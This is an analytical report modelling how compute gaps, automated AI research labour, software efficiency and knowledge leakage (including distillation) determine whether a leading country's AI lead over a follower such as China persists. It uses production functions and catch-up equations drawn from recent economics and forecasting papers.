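# Compute shares, automated research labour and whether an AI lead lasts

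## What compute and research labour each contribute to an AI lead

AI developers rely on two main inputs to improve their systems. Compute is the computing power of specialised AI chips, and research labour is the work of inventing methods, testing them and interpreting the results. Until recently people did nearly all of this research, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. American companies have far more compute than their Chinese rivals, partly because the US government restricts exports of the best chips, yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by months rather than years. Governments and companies disagree about how this gap will change once AI systems do most of the research. The side with more chips might extend its lead, or the side with fewer might make up for the shortage with better methods.

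Chips differ in capacity, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A lab or country's compute stock is the total it can use at a given time. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's stock was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times what it had two years earlier.

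### Three uses for the same chips

A lab uses its compute for training, experiments and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a finished model. Experiments come before training and consist of running trials at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and producing whole models that the lab never releases. Inference is running finished models, for customers or for the lab's own staff.

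Final training runs take a minority of what AI companies spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models took less than a tenth of it. Final runs took about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation performed is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

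Inference is the other large use of a lab's chips, and it grows as more people use the lab's models. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, much less than it spent on research. By 2025 it was splitting its compute about evenly between the two. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference.

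A chip cannot serve customers and run experiments at the same time, so a lab with a successful product has to rent more chips or take some from its researchers. A lab that cannot rent more has to do the latter. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares this position to that of a small manufacturer whose competitor owns ten factories. The small manufacturer can still make a good product, and a country with less compute can still train a competitive model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their chips for training. But the country with less compute tries fewer approaches and serves fewer users.

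### Software progress

More compute and better methods both improve models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" to mean everything apart from the chips: the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the choice of data, and the tools around the finished system. A developer's software level is how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute.

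In image recognition, the clearest historical case, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, regardless of the chips used. For language models, Forethought cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

Individual algorithmic advances can be small. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that discovered algorithmic improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. On a hundred-day run, that saves one day of the entire cluster's time, and the saving recurs in every later run that uses the improvements. The example keeps turning up in this debate because an AI system made the discovery.

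More efficient software gets more out of the same compute, so it can in principle make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose a follower has a seventh of the leader's chips and wants to train an equally good model at the same time, using the same share of its chips for training. Its software must be seven times as efficient as the leader's. At one doubling every eight months, the follower would have to be nearly two years ahead in software, which would be hard to achieve. It could manage with a smaller software lead by giving training a larger share of its chips, but only if it can do without some of its experiments.

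### When AI systems do the research

Automation of AI research is well under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. It also describes a complete research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or some $22 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

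In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Amodei sees it from inside an AI company, but he is also arguing for a policy.

The first effect is that research labour becomes plentiful. Forethought calculated in early 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But a copy may do less work than a human researcher. If the first systems able to do the whole job need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The computation needed falls as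 software improves.

The second effect, which is less obvious and matters more for a follower, is that labour stops being a separate input. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of automated researchers by multiplying the lab's inference compute by the software level and dividing by the compute that one researcher needs. A country with few chips and many gifted scientists used to have an advantage that export rules could not affect. Under full automation, a rival with seven times as many chips for inference runs seven times as many researchers of the same quality, and fourteen times as many if its software is also twice as efficient. Those researchers' experiments also use chips from the same stock.

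Opinions differ on how much they need those experiments. Researchers with time to think can design better tests, catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and extrapolate from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But some ideas only prove useful at scale, and Forethought concedes that the historical gains in software all came while researchers' stocks of compute were growing fast, so the added compute may explain much of those gains. Economists would ask whether thinking and compute are substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, or complements, so that a shortage of either limits progress. They describe this relationship mathematically with a production function.

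Anthropic expects the pace of fully automated research to depend entirely on the supply of compute, "or the speed of discovering various efficiencies". A follower's hopes of catching up depend on discovering those efficiencies.

### Gap, lead and leakage

The compute gap is the leader's compute stock divided by the follower's. A lead is the number of months since the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. People confuse the two, but one can be large while the other is small. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts US compute at nine times China's but the US lead in research and development at only a few months.

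Research speed grows less than in proportion to compute, just as nine teams working in parallel need more than a ninth of the time one team would take. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

That 3.5 is also much smaller than nine because no single project has a country's whole stock of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five American labs with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used for recommending videos, serving cloud customers or running smaller developers' models. A company's share of compute also doesn't show how much its AI lab can use. Google owned about a quarter of the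 world total, but its lab, Google DeepMind, may not have had more compute available than OpenAI, which owns very little and rents the rest.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only to gather enough chips for one lab to match the best American one. Suppose the leading country has seven times as many chips as the follower, and its largest lab uses a seventh of them. The follower could match that lab's chip count by pooling all its own chips, but this would leave nobody else in the country with any AI, so real pooling would stop well short of that. CSIS also expects the tactic to fail eventually, once training a single frontier model takes millions of chips.

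Leakage covers every way in which the leader's advances reach the follower. Some advances leak in the ordinary course of research, through publications, rumours and researchers who change jobs. Followers can also steal secret methods or the finished model, or practise distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of the leader's. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. They add that a follower can learn where to look just from knowing that something is possible.

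Leakage could save followers a large share of their research compute. If nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on something other than the final runs, a follower that knew what worked could have avoided using much of it. We would then expect followers to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs than OpenAI did. This is true of MiniMax but only barely of Z.ai, and Denain and Wu are right not to conclude much from three companies.

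The value of an AI lead depends on secrecy. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase most of it overnight by copying models or methods. Chips cannot be copied in this way, though smugglers move them and Chinese firms have rented them abroad.

### Two claims about automated research

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, describes AI self-improvement as a spectrum. According to the paper, labs have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, while full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people, is not yet possible but may be near. When the paper was published, people still disagreed about whether full self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have effects that play out gradually.

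Anthropic and many American "tech hawks" hold that the lead could be decisive. Amodei argued in 2025 that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu). According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), more compute lets a lab run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. This cycle speeds up as models take over the research. The company thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts soon against chip smuggling, offshore access and distillation. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but without the policy proposals. If software improvements alone can drive rapid progress, whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms goes faster and gets further first, and power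 could end up in one country or even one company. They estimate a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone would keep accelerating, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

On this view, the compute gap matters most now, just before the self-improvement loop closes. The view also supports two policies that seem contradictory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes limiting the speed of self-improvement at home while maintaining export controls. Rhodium Group explains that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

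The opposing camp, which Rhodium Group identifies with Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, sees self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. On this view, tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance and lose the chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Others add that developers learn to use compute more efficiently when it is scarce. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts how this argument developed around the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose V3 model of December 2024 introduced changes that made training and running it much cheaper. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, describes Chinese firms as making progress without relying on sheer quantities of hardware, and a commentary in Lawfare points out that three years of chip controls opened no durable gap in capability, and the gap instead narrowed.

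Both camps can explain that last fact, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, to American chips obtained through loopholes, and to distillation, which itself requires some minimum amount of compute. If that is right, the record shows what is possible with leakage, but it is little evidence of how a follower would do with only its own chips and ideas. Both camps also have money at stake, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and Nvidia sells chips.

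The sceptical position also combines the belief that self-improvement will be gradual with the belief that a lead won't last, but neither implies the other. Gradual self-improvement could still favour the leader a little more each year, and abrupt self-improvement could spread to followers within weeks. Davidson and colleagues describe a slow version that might favour China, in which progress depends on new chip factories and industrial capacity matters more than the current stock of chips.

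The question is whether the ratio of compute stocks decides who leads once AI systems do the research, or whether a follower can make up for having less compute with better research and borrowed ideas. Formal models can show which assumptions lead to which answer. Lab budgets give some evidence of how firms have substituted between researchers and chips as prices changed, and surveys and forecasts record what people close to the work expect. A few experiments directly measure how much compute a better researcher saves. The closest real-world test is the Chinese labs, which have been short of chips since the first American export controls in October 2022.

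## How research output depends on compute and labour

Whether better thinking can make up for missing chips depends on how a lab turns the two into progress. Whitfill and Wu describe this with one equation:

Ȧ = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the lab's software level, and Ȧ is how fast it rises. K is experimental compute and L is research labour. F combines K and L into the lab's research input. The constant θ sets the overall scale and cancels out of any comparison between two labs.

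The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, θ A^(φ−1) F^λ. When φ is below 1, this rate falls as software improves because each further percentage gain is harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses central values equivalent to φ = 0.75. Each doubling of software then lowers the growth rate by about 16%, unless research input rises to compensate.

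λ is the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 1 a lab that doubles its research input progresses twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 it progresses only 41% faster, because researchers working side by side duplicate one another's work. Forethought uses 0.6.

For F, Whitfill and Wu choose a form that economists often use for two inputs:

F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the most disputed parameter. If σ is below 1, a lab's compute limits its research output, however much labour it adds. Near 0, the lab needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions, and an extra researcher without extra chips adds nothing. At 1, the formula reduces to K^γ L^(1−γ), and more labour can make up for any shortage of compute, though each further loss of compute takes more labour to offset. Above 1, the lab could make progress with labour alone.

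The weight γ measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and its value depends on the units. If each input is measured in multiples of the leader's own stock, γ = 0.5 means that 1% more compute raises the leader's research input by 0.5%, an elasticity of 0.5. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this elasticity equals compute's share of research spending in a lab that minimises its costs, so γ = 0.5 describes a lab that spends equally on compute and labour.

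F also has constant returns to scale, so doubling both compute and labour doubles the research input. This property determines how a leader and a follower compare once AI systems supply the labour.

### When software growth runs away

Suppose AI systems do all the research and a lab's compute stays fixed, so that the lab gains researchers only by improving its software. Whitfill and Wu ask when the self-improvement loop then makes software grow explosively, and the answer depends on σ:

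- if σ is below 1, only when φ > 1
- if σ equals 1, when φ + (1−γ)λ > 1
- if σ is above 1, when φ + λ > 1

With σ above 1, labour can eventually do nearly all the work, so research input grows in proportion to software and the exponent λ applies in full. At σ = 1, labour accounts for only part of research input, so the feedback loop is weaker. With σ below 1, research input stops rising once labour is abundant, because the fixed stock of experimental compute limits it. Software progress can then accelerate only through the A^φ term, and only if φ exceeds 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. If so, a constant team of human researchers would already have been enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

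With Forethought's central values of φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and equal weights, whether the relevant sum exceeds the threshold of 1 depends on σ. The sum is 1.35 if σ is above 1 and 1.05 if σ equals 1. If σ is below 1, only φ counts, and 0.75 is too low. Forethought assumes σ = 1, so its central case exceeds the threshold by only 0.05.

Even when fixed compute caps a lab's research input, more labour can speed up progress for a time. At σ = 0.7 with equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies that input by about 5. At λ = 0.6, progress is at first 2.6 times as fast, then slows as ideas get harder to find.

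These conditions can be used without believing that software will ever become infinitely good. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who work with such models expect reality to depart from them before growth becomes infinite. The models are useful if they fit much of the growth before that point.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research effort by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by roughly 16 points since early 2025, so the gain was about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the engineers probably exaggerated.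 But the survey predates the acceleration that Amodei describes, and Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising.

### A follower with a seventh of the compute

Whitfill and Wu study one lab at a time, but their function can also compare two. This example assumes that people still do the research, that compute and labour have equal weights, and that both labs have the same software, the same λ and the same number of researchers. If the leader has seven times the follower's compute, the follower's research input is 50% of the leader's at σ = 2.58, 38% at σ = 1 and 31% at σ = 0.7. (The first value of σ is one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates from lab budgets, and the last is only an illustration.) In each case, the sevenfold shortage of compute reduces research input by far less than sevenfold, because the follower has as many researchers as the leader.

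The follower can try to close the rest of the gap by hiring. At σ = 2.58, it needs about 2.4 times the leader's labour to match the leader's research input, which a country with many engineers might manage. At σ = 1, it needs 7 times as much. At σ = 0.7, no amount of labour is enough. Even unlimited labour can offset a compute gap of at most (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)), about 5 here, so the follower could not exceed 72% of the leader's research input.

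If the leader has 7 times the follower's compute, no amount of extra labour can close the gap once σ falls below about 0.74. This threshold depends considerably on γ, the weight on compute. At σ = 0.7 and γ = 0.3, the follower could offset a gap of 7 with 6.7 times the leader's labour, and unlimited labour could offset a gap of nearly 17. At the same σ but with γ = 0.7, even unlimited labour could not offset a gap of 2.5. Estimates of σ alone are therefore not enough to determine how far labour can replace compute.

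### What changes when both sides automate

Once AI systems can do the research, Whitfill and Wu write labour as

L = H + A I / c

where H is human labour, I is the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and c is the compute that one of them needs. Suppose the human part has become negligible. Let R be all the compute that a lab gives to research, with a share s going to experiments and the rest to running researchers. Research input is then F(sR, (1−s)AR/c). Both inputs contain R, and because of constant returns it can move outside the function:

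F(sR, (1−s)AR/c) = R × F(s, (1−s)A/c)

If the two labs have equal software, split their compute the same way and need the same compute per researcher, the last factor is the same for both. The ratio of their research inputs then equals the ratio of their compute, whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu do not state this result themselves, and it follows from their equations only under these assumptions.

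The follower improves its software at gap^(−λ) times the leader's speed, where the gap is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. With a gap of 7, the leader is 2.6 times as fast as the follower at λ = 0.5, 3.2 times as fast at λ = 0.6 and 7 times as fast at λ = 1. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast corresponds to a λ of about 0.5.

With human researchers, equal staffs and σ = 1, the sevenfold compute gap reduced the follower's research input by a factor of 2.6. After automation, the gap reduces it by the full factor of 7, because having fewer chips also means having fewer researchers. σ no longer affects the relative speed of two equally advanced labs, but it still determines whether software growth becomes runaway and how much a software advantage is worth.

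The change is gradual if people still contribute to the research. Suppose each side starts with human researchers who do as much work as the leader's automated ones. The leader's total research output is then 1.75 times the follower's. After software has improved tenfold on both sides, the ratio is 4.5, and as the human share shrinks it approaches 7, the ratio of the two sides' automated labour. Having more scientists therefore helps a follower most early on.

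The sevenfold ratio is between the two developers' research compute, and it can differ from the ratio between their total stocks. If a leader has seven times as many chips as a follower but uses half of them to serve customers, it has only 3.5 times the research compute of a follower that serves nobody, though the follower forgoes the revenue from customers.

### How much better the follower's software would have to be

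A follower with a sevenfold software advantage can run as many automated researchers as the leader, but only a seventh as many experiments. Its research input is therefore the same as that of the follower with equal human staff, at 31 to 50% of the leader's for the three values of σ. To match the leader's research input, it needs a software advantage of more than sevenfold.

The table shows the software advantage that would equalise research input when the gap is 7 and the weights are equal. In the third column, both labs put half their research compute into experiments. In the last column, the follower chooses its own best split, and the leader keeps the half-and-half split, which is already its best.

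| σ | Labour needed if people do the research | Software advantage needed, equal split | Software advantage needed, best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.4 times | 17 times | 11 times |
| 1 | 7 times | 49 times | 49 times |
| 0.7 | no amount suffices | no amount suffices | about 1,300 times |
| 0.5 | no amount suffices | no amount suffices | no amount suffices |

Choosing how to split its chips helps a follower with excellent software, because it needs few of them to run its automated researchers and can use the rest for experiments. This at most doubles its experimental compute, which is enough to make the task possible at σ = 0.7, though the requirements are still absurdly high. Below about σ = 0.64, the task is impossible.

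Even these figures overstate the follower's chances, because a follower with more advanced software has already found the easier ideas and gets slower percentage growth from the same research input. To keep its advantage, the follower has to match the leader's growth rate. With σ = 1 and Forethought's central values, its software would have to be about 14 billion times as efficient as the leader's, or roughly ten orders of magnitude. Forethought guesses that only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement remain after full automation before software reaches its limits. In this version of the model, a follower might get ahead for a while with a lucky discovery, but it cannot stay ahead in software by its own efforts.

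All this assumes, questionably, that better software supplies more researchers but does nothing for experiments. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a lab also needs only half the chips to run a test that reaches a given capability. If software makes experimental compute go as far as it makes inference compute go, A multiplies both inputs, and a sevenfold software advantage makes up for a sevenfold gap in research input at every value of σ. Whether the follower needs software 7 times as good or cannot catch up at all therefore depends on whether more efficient software reduces the compute needed for the necessary experiments. It probably does for experiments that test behaviour at a given capability, but it does not for those that test whether a method works on the largest cluster.

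### How far behind the follower settles

A slower follower does not necessarily fall ever further behind in time. Suppose that all inputs on both sides grow 2.5-fold a year, with the follower always at a seventh of the leader, and that nothing leaks. The follower's inputs today equal the leader's of 2.1 years ago. If it obeys the same equation and began from the same position, it repeats the leader's history 2.1 years late, with the same software and the same training runs. The lag is

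ln(gap) / growth rate of inputs = ln 7 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1 years

None of σ, λ and φ appears in it.

This is consistent with the earlier result on speed. If the two labs start level, the follower moves at gap^(−λ) times the leader's speed and falls behind, while the leader works on harder problems. Once the follower is 2.1 years behind, its problems are easier by enough that its software grows at the same percentage rate as the leader's with a seventh of the compute. The lag settles only if growth is not runaway and both labs keep dividing their compute in the same proportions as each other.

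Faster growth in compute shortens the lag. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which would put the follower 1.6 years behind. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same compute gap would put the follower 4.8 years behind. A general slowdown in chip production would therefore lengthen the lead in time, even if each country's share of the total stayed the same. The best Chinese models trail by much less than this calculation implies, probably because of leakage and because the compute gap between individual labs is smaller than the national one.

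If growth does run away, the starting point matters more. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds that when a lab diverts a constant share of its automated workforce to other uses, such as safety research, this only delays the explosion, multiplying the time it takes by the remaining share raised to the power −λ. A follower with a seventh of the leader's workforce is mathematically equivalent to a leader that has diverted six-sevenths of its own. If the leader needs a year to get from full automation to the explosion, a follower that starts level needs 2.6 years at λ = 0.5. If the leader needs three months, the follower is only about five months late.

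In this scenario, a five-month lag could mean an enormous gap in capability. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In one of his equations, for example, each generation's capability equals the previous generation's capability plus its square, so capability that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. A rival that stays exactly one generation behind has half the leader's capability at first and one forty-third of it three generations later.

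### Limits on working in parallel

The gap^(−λ) result assumes that λ is the same at every scale, so that seven times the compute gives a small lab the same proportional increase in speed as a vast one. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this assumption is wrong. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, since they would have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) therefore caps a lab's effective research input at whichever is scarcer, its raw input or its "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing work and combining the results.

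AI research output has a ceiling for two reasons. First, training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single one finish sooner. Second, a million automated researchers need different things to do and some way of learning from each other's results. They are easier to coordinate than people because each copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same logs. But they also share blind spots, so the millionth copy may add little.

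A ceiling on how much research input the tools can use helps a follower, at least at first. Suppose the leader's tools can use only half of its research input, and the follower has the same tools and a seventh of the input. The leader's effective input is then 3.5 times the follower's. If the tools can use only a seventh of the leader's input or less, the gap disappears, and the leader's extra chips are useful only for training larger models or serving customers. However, the ceiling can rise. Trammell treats raising it as a research problem in its own right, and a leader with idle chips has a strong incentive to work on it.

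The ceiling's effect on an explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelisation technology keeps up with research inputs, the standard results still hold. If it grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases is true. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

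Compute can also be used to make each automated researcher more intelligent, which, Trammell points out, the ceiling on their number does not limit. This may well take a larger training run, for which the leader's chips would again be an advantage.

Even without a ceiling, the result depends on which inputs the penalty λ applies to. Forethought's main equation applies it to experiments and labour together, as Whitfill and Wu do, which makes a follower with a seventh of the compute 3.2 times slower. But when Forethought estimates how much full automation would speed up research, it applies the penalty only to the number of researchers working in parallel. There, replacing each person with 30 AI systems speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having each system think 30 times as fast speeds it up by another factor of 5.5. Applied to two labs, this version raises the exponent on compute from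 0.6 to 0.8 and makes the follower 4.7 times slower.

In this version the elasticity of substitution is still 1, but experiments and labour each have their own exponent, and after automation the follower's speed depends on the sum of the two. Ord gets the same kind of result from a simpler model without experiments, in which labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. With software held equal, progress in that model is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. The derivation above needed only constant returns to scale, so the finding that compute sets relative speed does not rely on the constant-elasticity function. The size of the handicap depends on the exponents, and economists have mostly borrowed or guessed their values.

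Counting compute in H100-equivalents also leaves out Forethought's distinction between more researchers and faster ones. Many slow chips can have the same total capacity as a few fast ones, but automated researchers may think more slowly on them and experiments may take longer. If export controls restrict a follower to slower chips, it could be further behind than the count suggests.

Ord points out that each turn of the self-improvement loop takes time, such as the months needed to design and train the next model. He proves that capability can go to infinity in finite time only if this "generation time" shrinks towards zero fast enough, and he thinks it highly unlikely that it can keep shrinking. Growth could still be faster than exponential. If there is a minimum generation time, then beyond some point neither a leader nor a follower can get its next model sooner by adding chips. The leader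 can still make each generation better, as in the example where the rival stays one generation behind and its relative capability collapses.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The sevenfold result also assumes full automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI models the period before it, when AI systems can do only a share α of research tasks and people do the rest. The paper treats the tasks as complements, so a shortage of work on some of them limits total output. Even with unlimited AI labour, a lab's research capacity could not exceed H(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where H is its human workforce and σ now measures how easily one research task replaces another.

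His formula can show how the value of chips changes as automation proceeds. Suppose two labs have equal human staffs, the leader has 7 times the follower's inference compute, and the leader's chips supply 100 times as much labour as its people. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the leader has only 1.2 times the follower's research capacity when AI can do half the tasks, because both labs are limited by the work their people must still do. The ratio rises to 4.5 at 90% automation and 6.6 at 99%. If this is roughly right, close competition during partial automation is weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

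In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs two kinds of progress. Capability has to improve fast enough to keep shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency, meaning the output from each unit of compute on tasks already automated, has to improve fast enough to enlarge the automated workforce. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Without efficiency gains, the lab spreads a fixed workforce over more tasks as capability improves.

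Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides its historical growth rate by the growth rate of research staff and gets 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses the rising length of tasks that AI models can complete and gets 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. This is a disadvantage for a country short of chips, because the automated workforce is the product of efficiency and inference compute. The follower has a seventh of the AI labour, which matters if that labour is the scarce input.

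The model leaves out experimental and training compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop the process. It also holds human labour fixed, as Whitfill and Wu do.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in the whole economy if tasks are automated fast enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A low elasticity is thus less of an obstacle if fewer and fewer tasks limit progress. But this reasoning applies to tasks that AI can take over from people, and an experiment that needs ten thousand chips still needs them when AI designs it.

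### Separate shortages of experiments, training and inference

This report has so far used one ratio to describe the follower's whole disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues separate the uses of compute, any of which can become the bottleneck. If a follower has a seventh of the leader's total compute, the gap may be much larger in one use than in another.

In a second version of their equation, Whitfill and Wu use the number of experiments near the size of the frontier model as the input, rather than experimental compute itself. They calculate this number by dividing experimental compute by training compute, with an allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. Suppose the leader spends nine times as much compute on experiments as on its final training run, a ratio close to the estimate for OpenAI in 2024. If a follower has a seventh of the leader's total compute and does a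 training run of the same size, the compute it has left for experiments is less than half of what the training run used. The leader can then run 21 times as many frontier experiments as the follower, although it has only seven times the total compute.

The follower could instead train a model a seventh of the size. It can then run as many experiments as the leader, each sized in proportion to its own frontier model. If both sides have abundant researchers and experiments are the bottleneck, the follower improves its software just as fast, so the rule that compute sets relative speed doesn't hold in this case. But the follower has made its discoveries at a smaller scale, and its model is still smaller.

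The value of better software depends on how it combines with training compute. Analysts usually multiply the two, so software seven times as efficient makes up for a training run one seventh the size. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. If the leader's A equals its T, a follower with the same algorithms and a seventh of the compute has one forty-ninth of the leader's capability, compared with one seventh under simple multiplication, and improving its software further would not increase that share.

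The evidence somewhat favours this alternative. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, was about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This may be because good algorithms need large scale. It may also be because labs with growing clusters looked for methods that suit them, in which case a lab that expected to stay short of compute would look for different ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic groups already do this to some extent. In this model, a follower's best chance is to look for methods that the leader has no reason to pursue.

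The leader's extra chips may currently help least when used for inference. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for competitions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. A leader that spent seven times as much on such agents would have gained little. This is one narrow task, and the point at which agents stop finding improvements changes with each generation of models. OpenAI evidently found more uses for such agents, since it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

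The gap may not stay at 7 either. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better models earn more money, which pays for more chips. They note that the loop can describe a single company as well as a whole economy. A follower that matches the leader's research but has too few chips to serve customers misses out on that revenue. Export controls may also stop it from buying the best chips even when it has the money.

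## Models of a leader and a follower with unequal compute

The 2.1-year lag in the previous section assumed that no knowledge leaks from the leader to the follower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country and lets the follower learn from the leader. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model to study how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause AI development, which depends on how fast a country with less compute can catch up.

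### A follower that learns from the leader

The leader starts with AI that has automated machine-learning engineering and finishes with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of the leader's compute going into research, this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, as in the single-lab equation when λ is 0.5, and the same compute becomes up to ten times as productive as models improve.

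The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research works like the leader's, but with less compute. The second term is leakage, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, the follower gains a fraction δ of the capability gap through leakage. This is equivalent to giving every advance the same chance of leaking each month, so an advance stays private for 1/δ months on average. Leakage stops once the follower catches up.

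Suppose the leader halts. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while leakage closes a fixed fraction of whatever remains, so the follower slows down as it gets close. If a is the follower's own research speed and G is the capability gap at the halt, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. The term δG/a compares leakage with own research at the moment of the halt. If it is close to zero, a follower that had been keeping pace needs about as many months as it was behind. If it is large, the follower needs much longer. Take a follower that is six months behind and owes four-fifths of its progress to leakage. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months, then needs another six for the rest.

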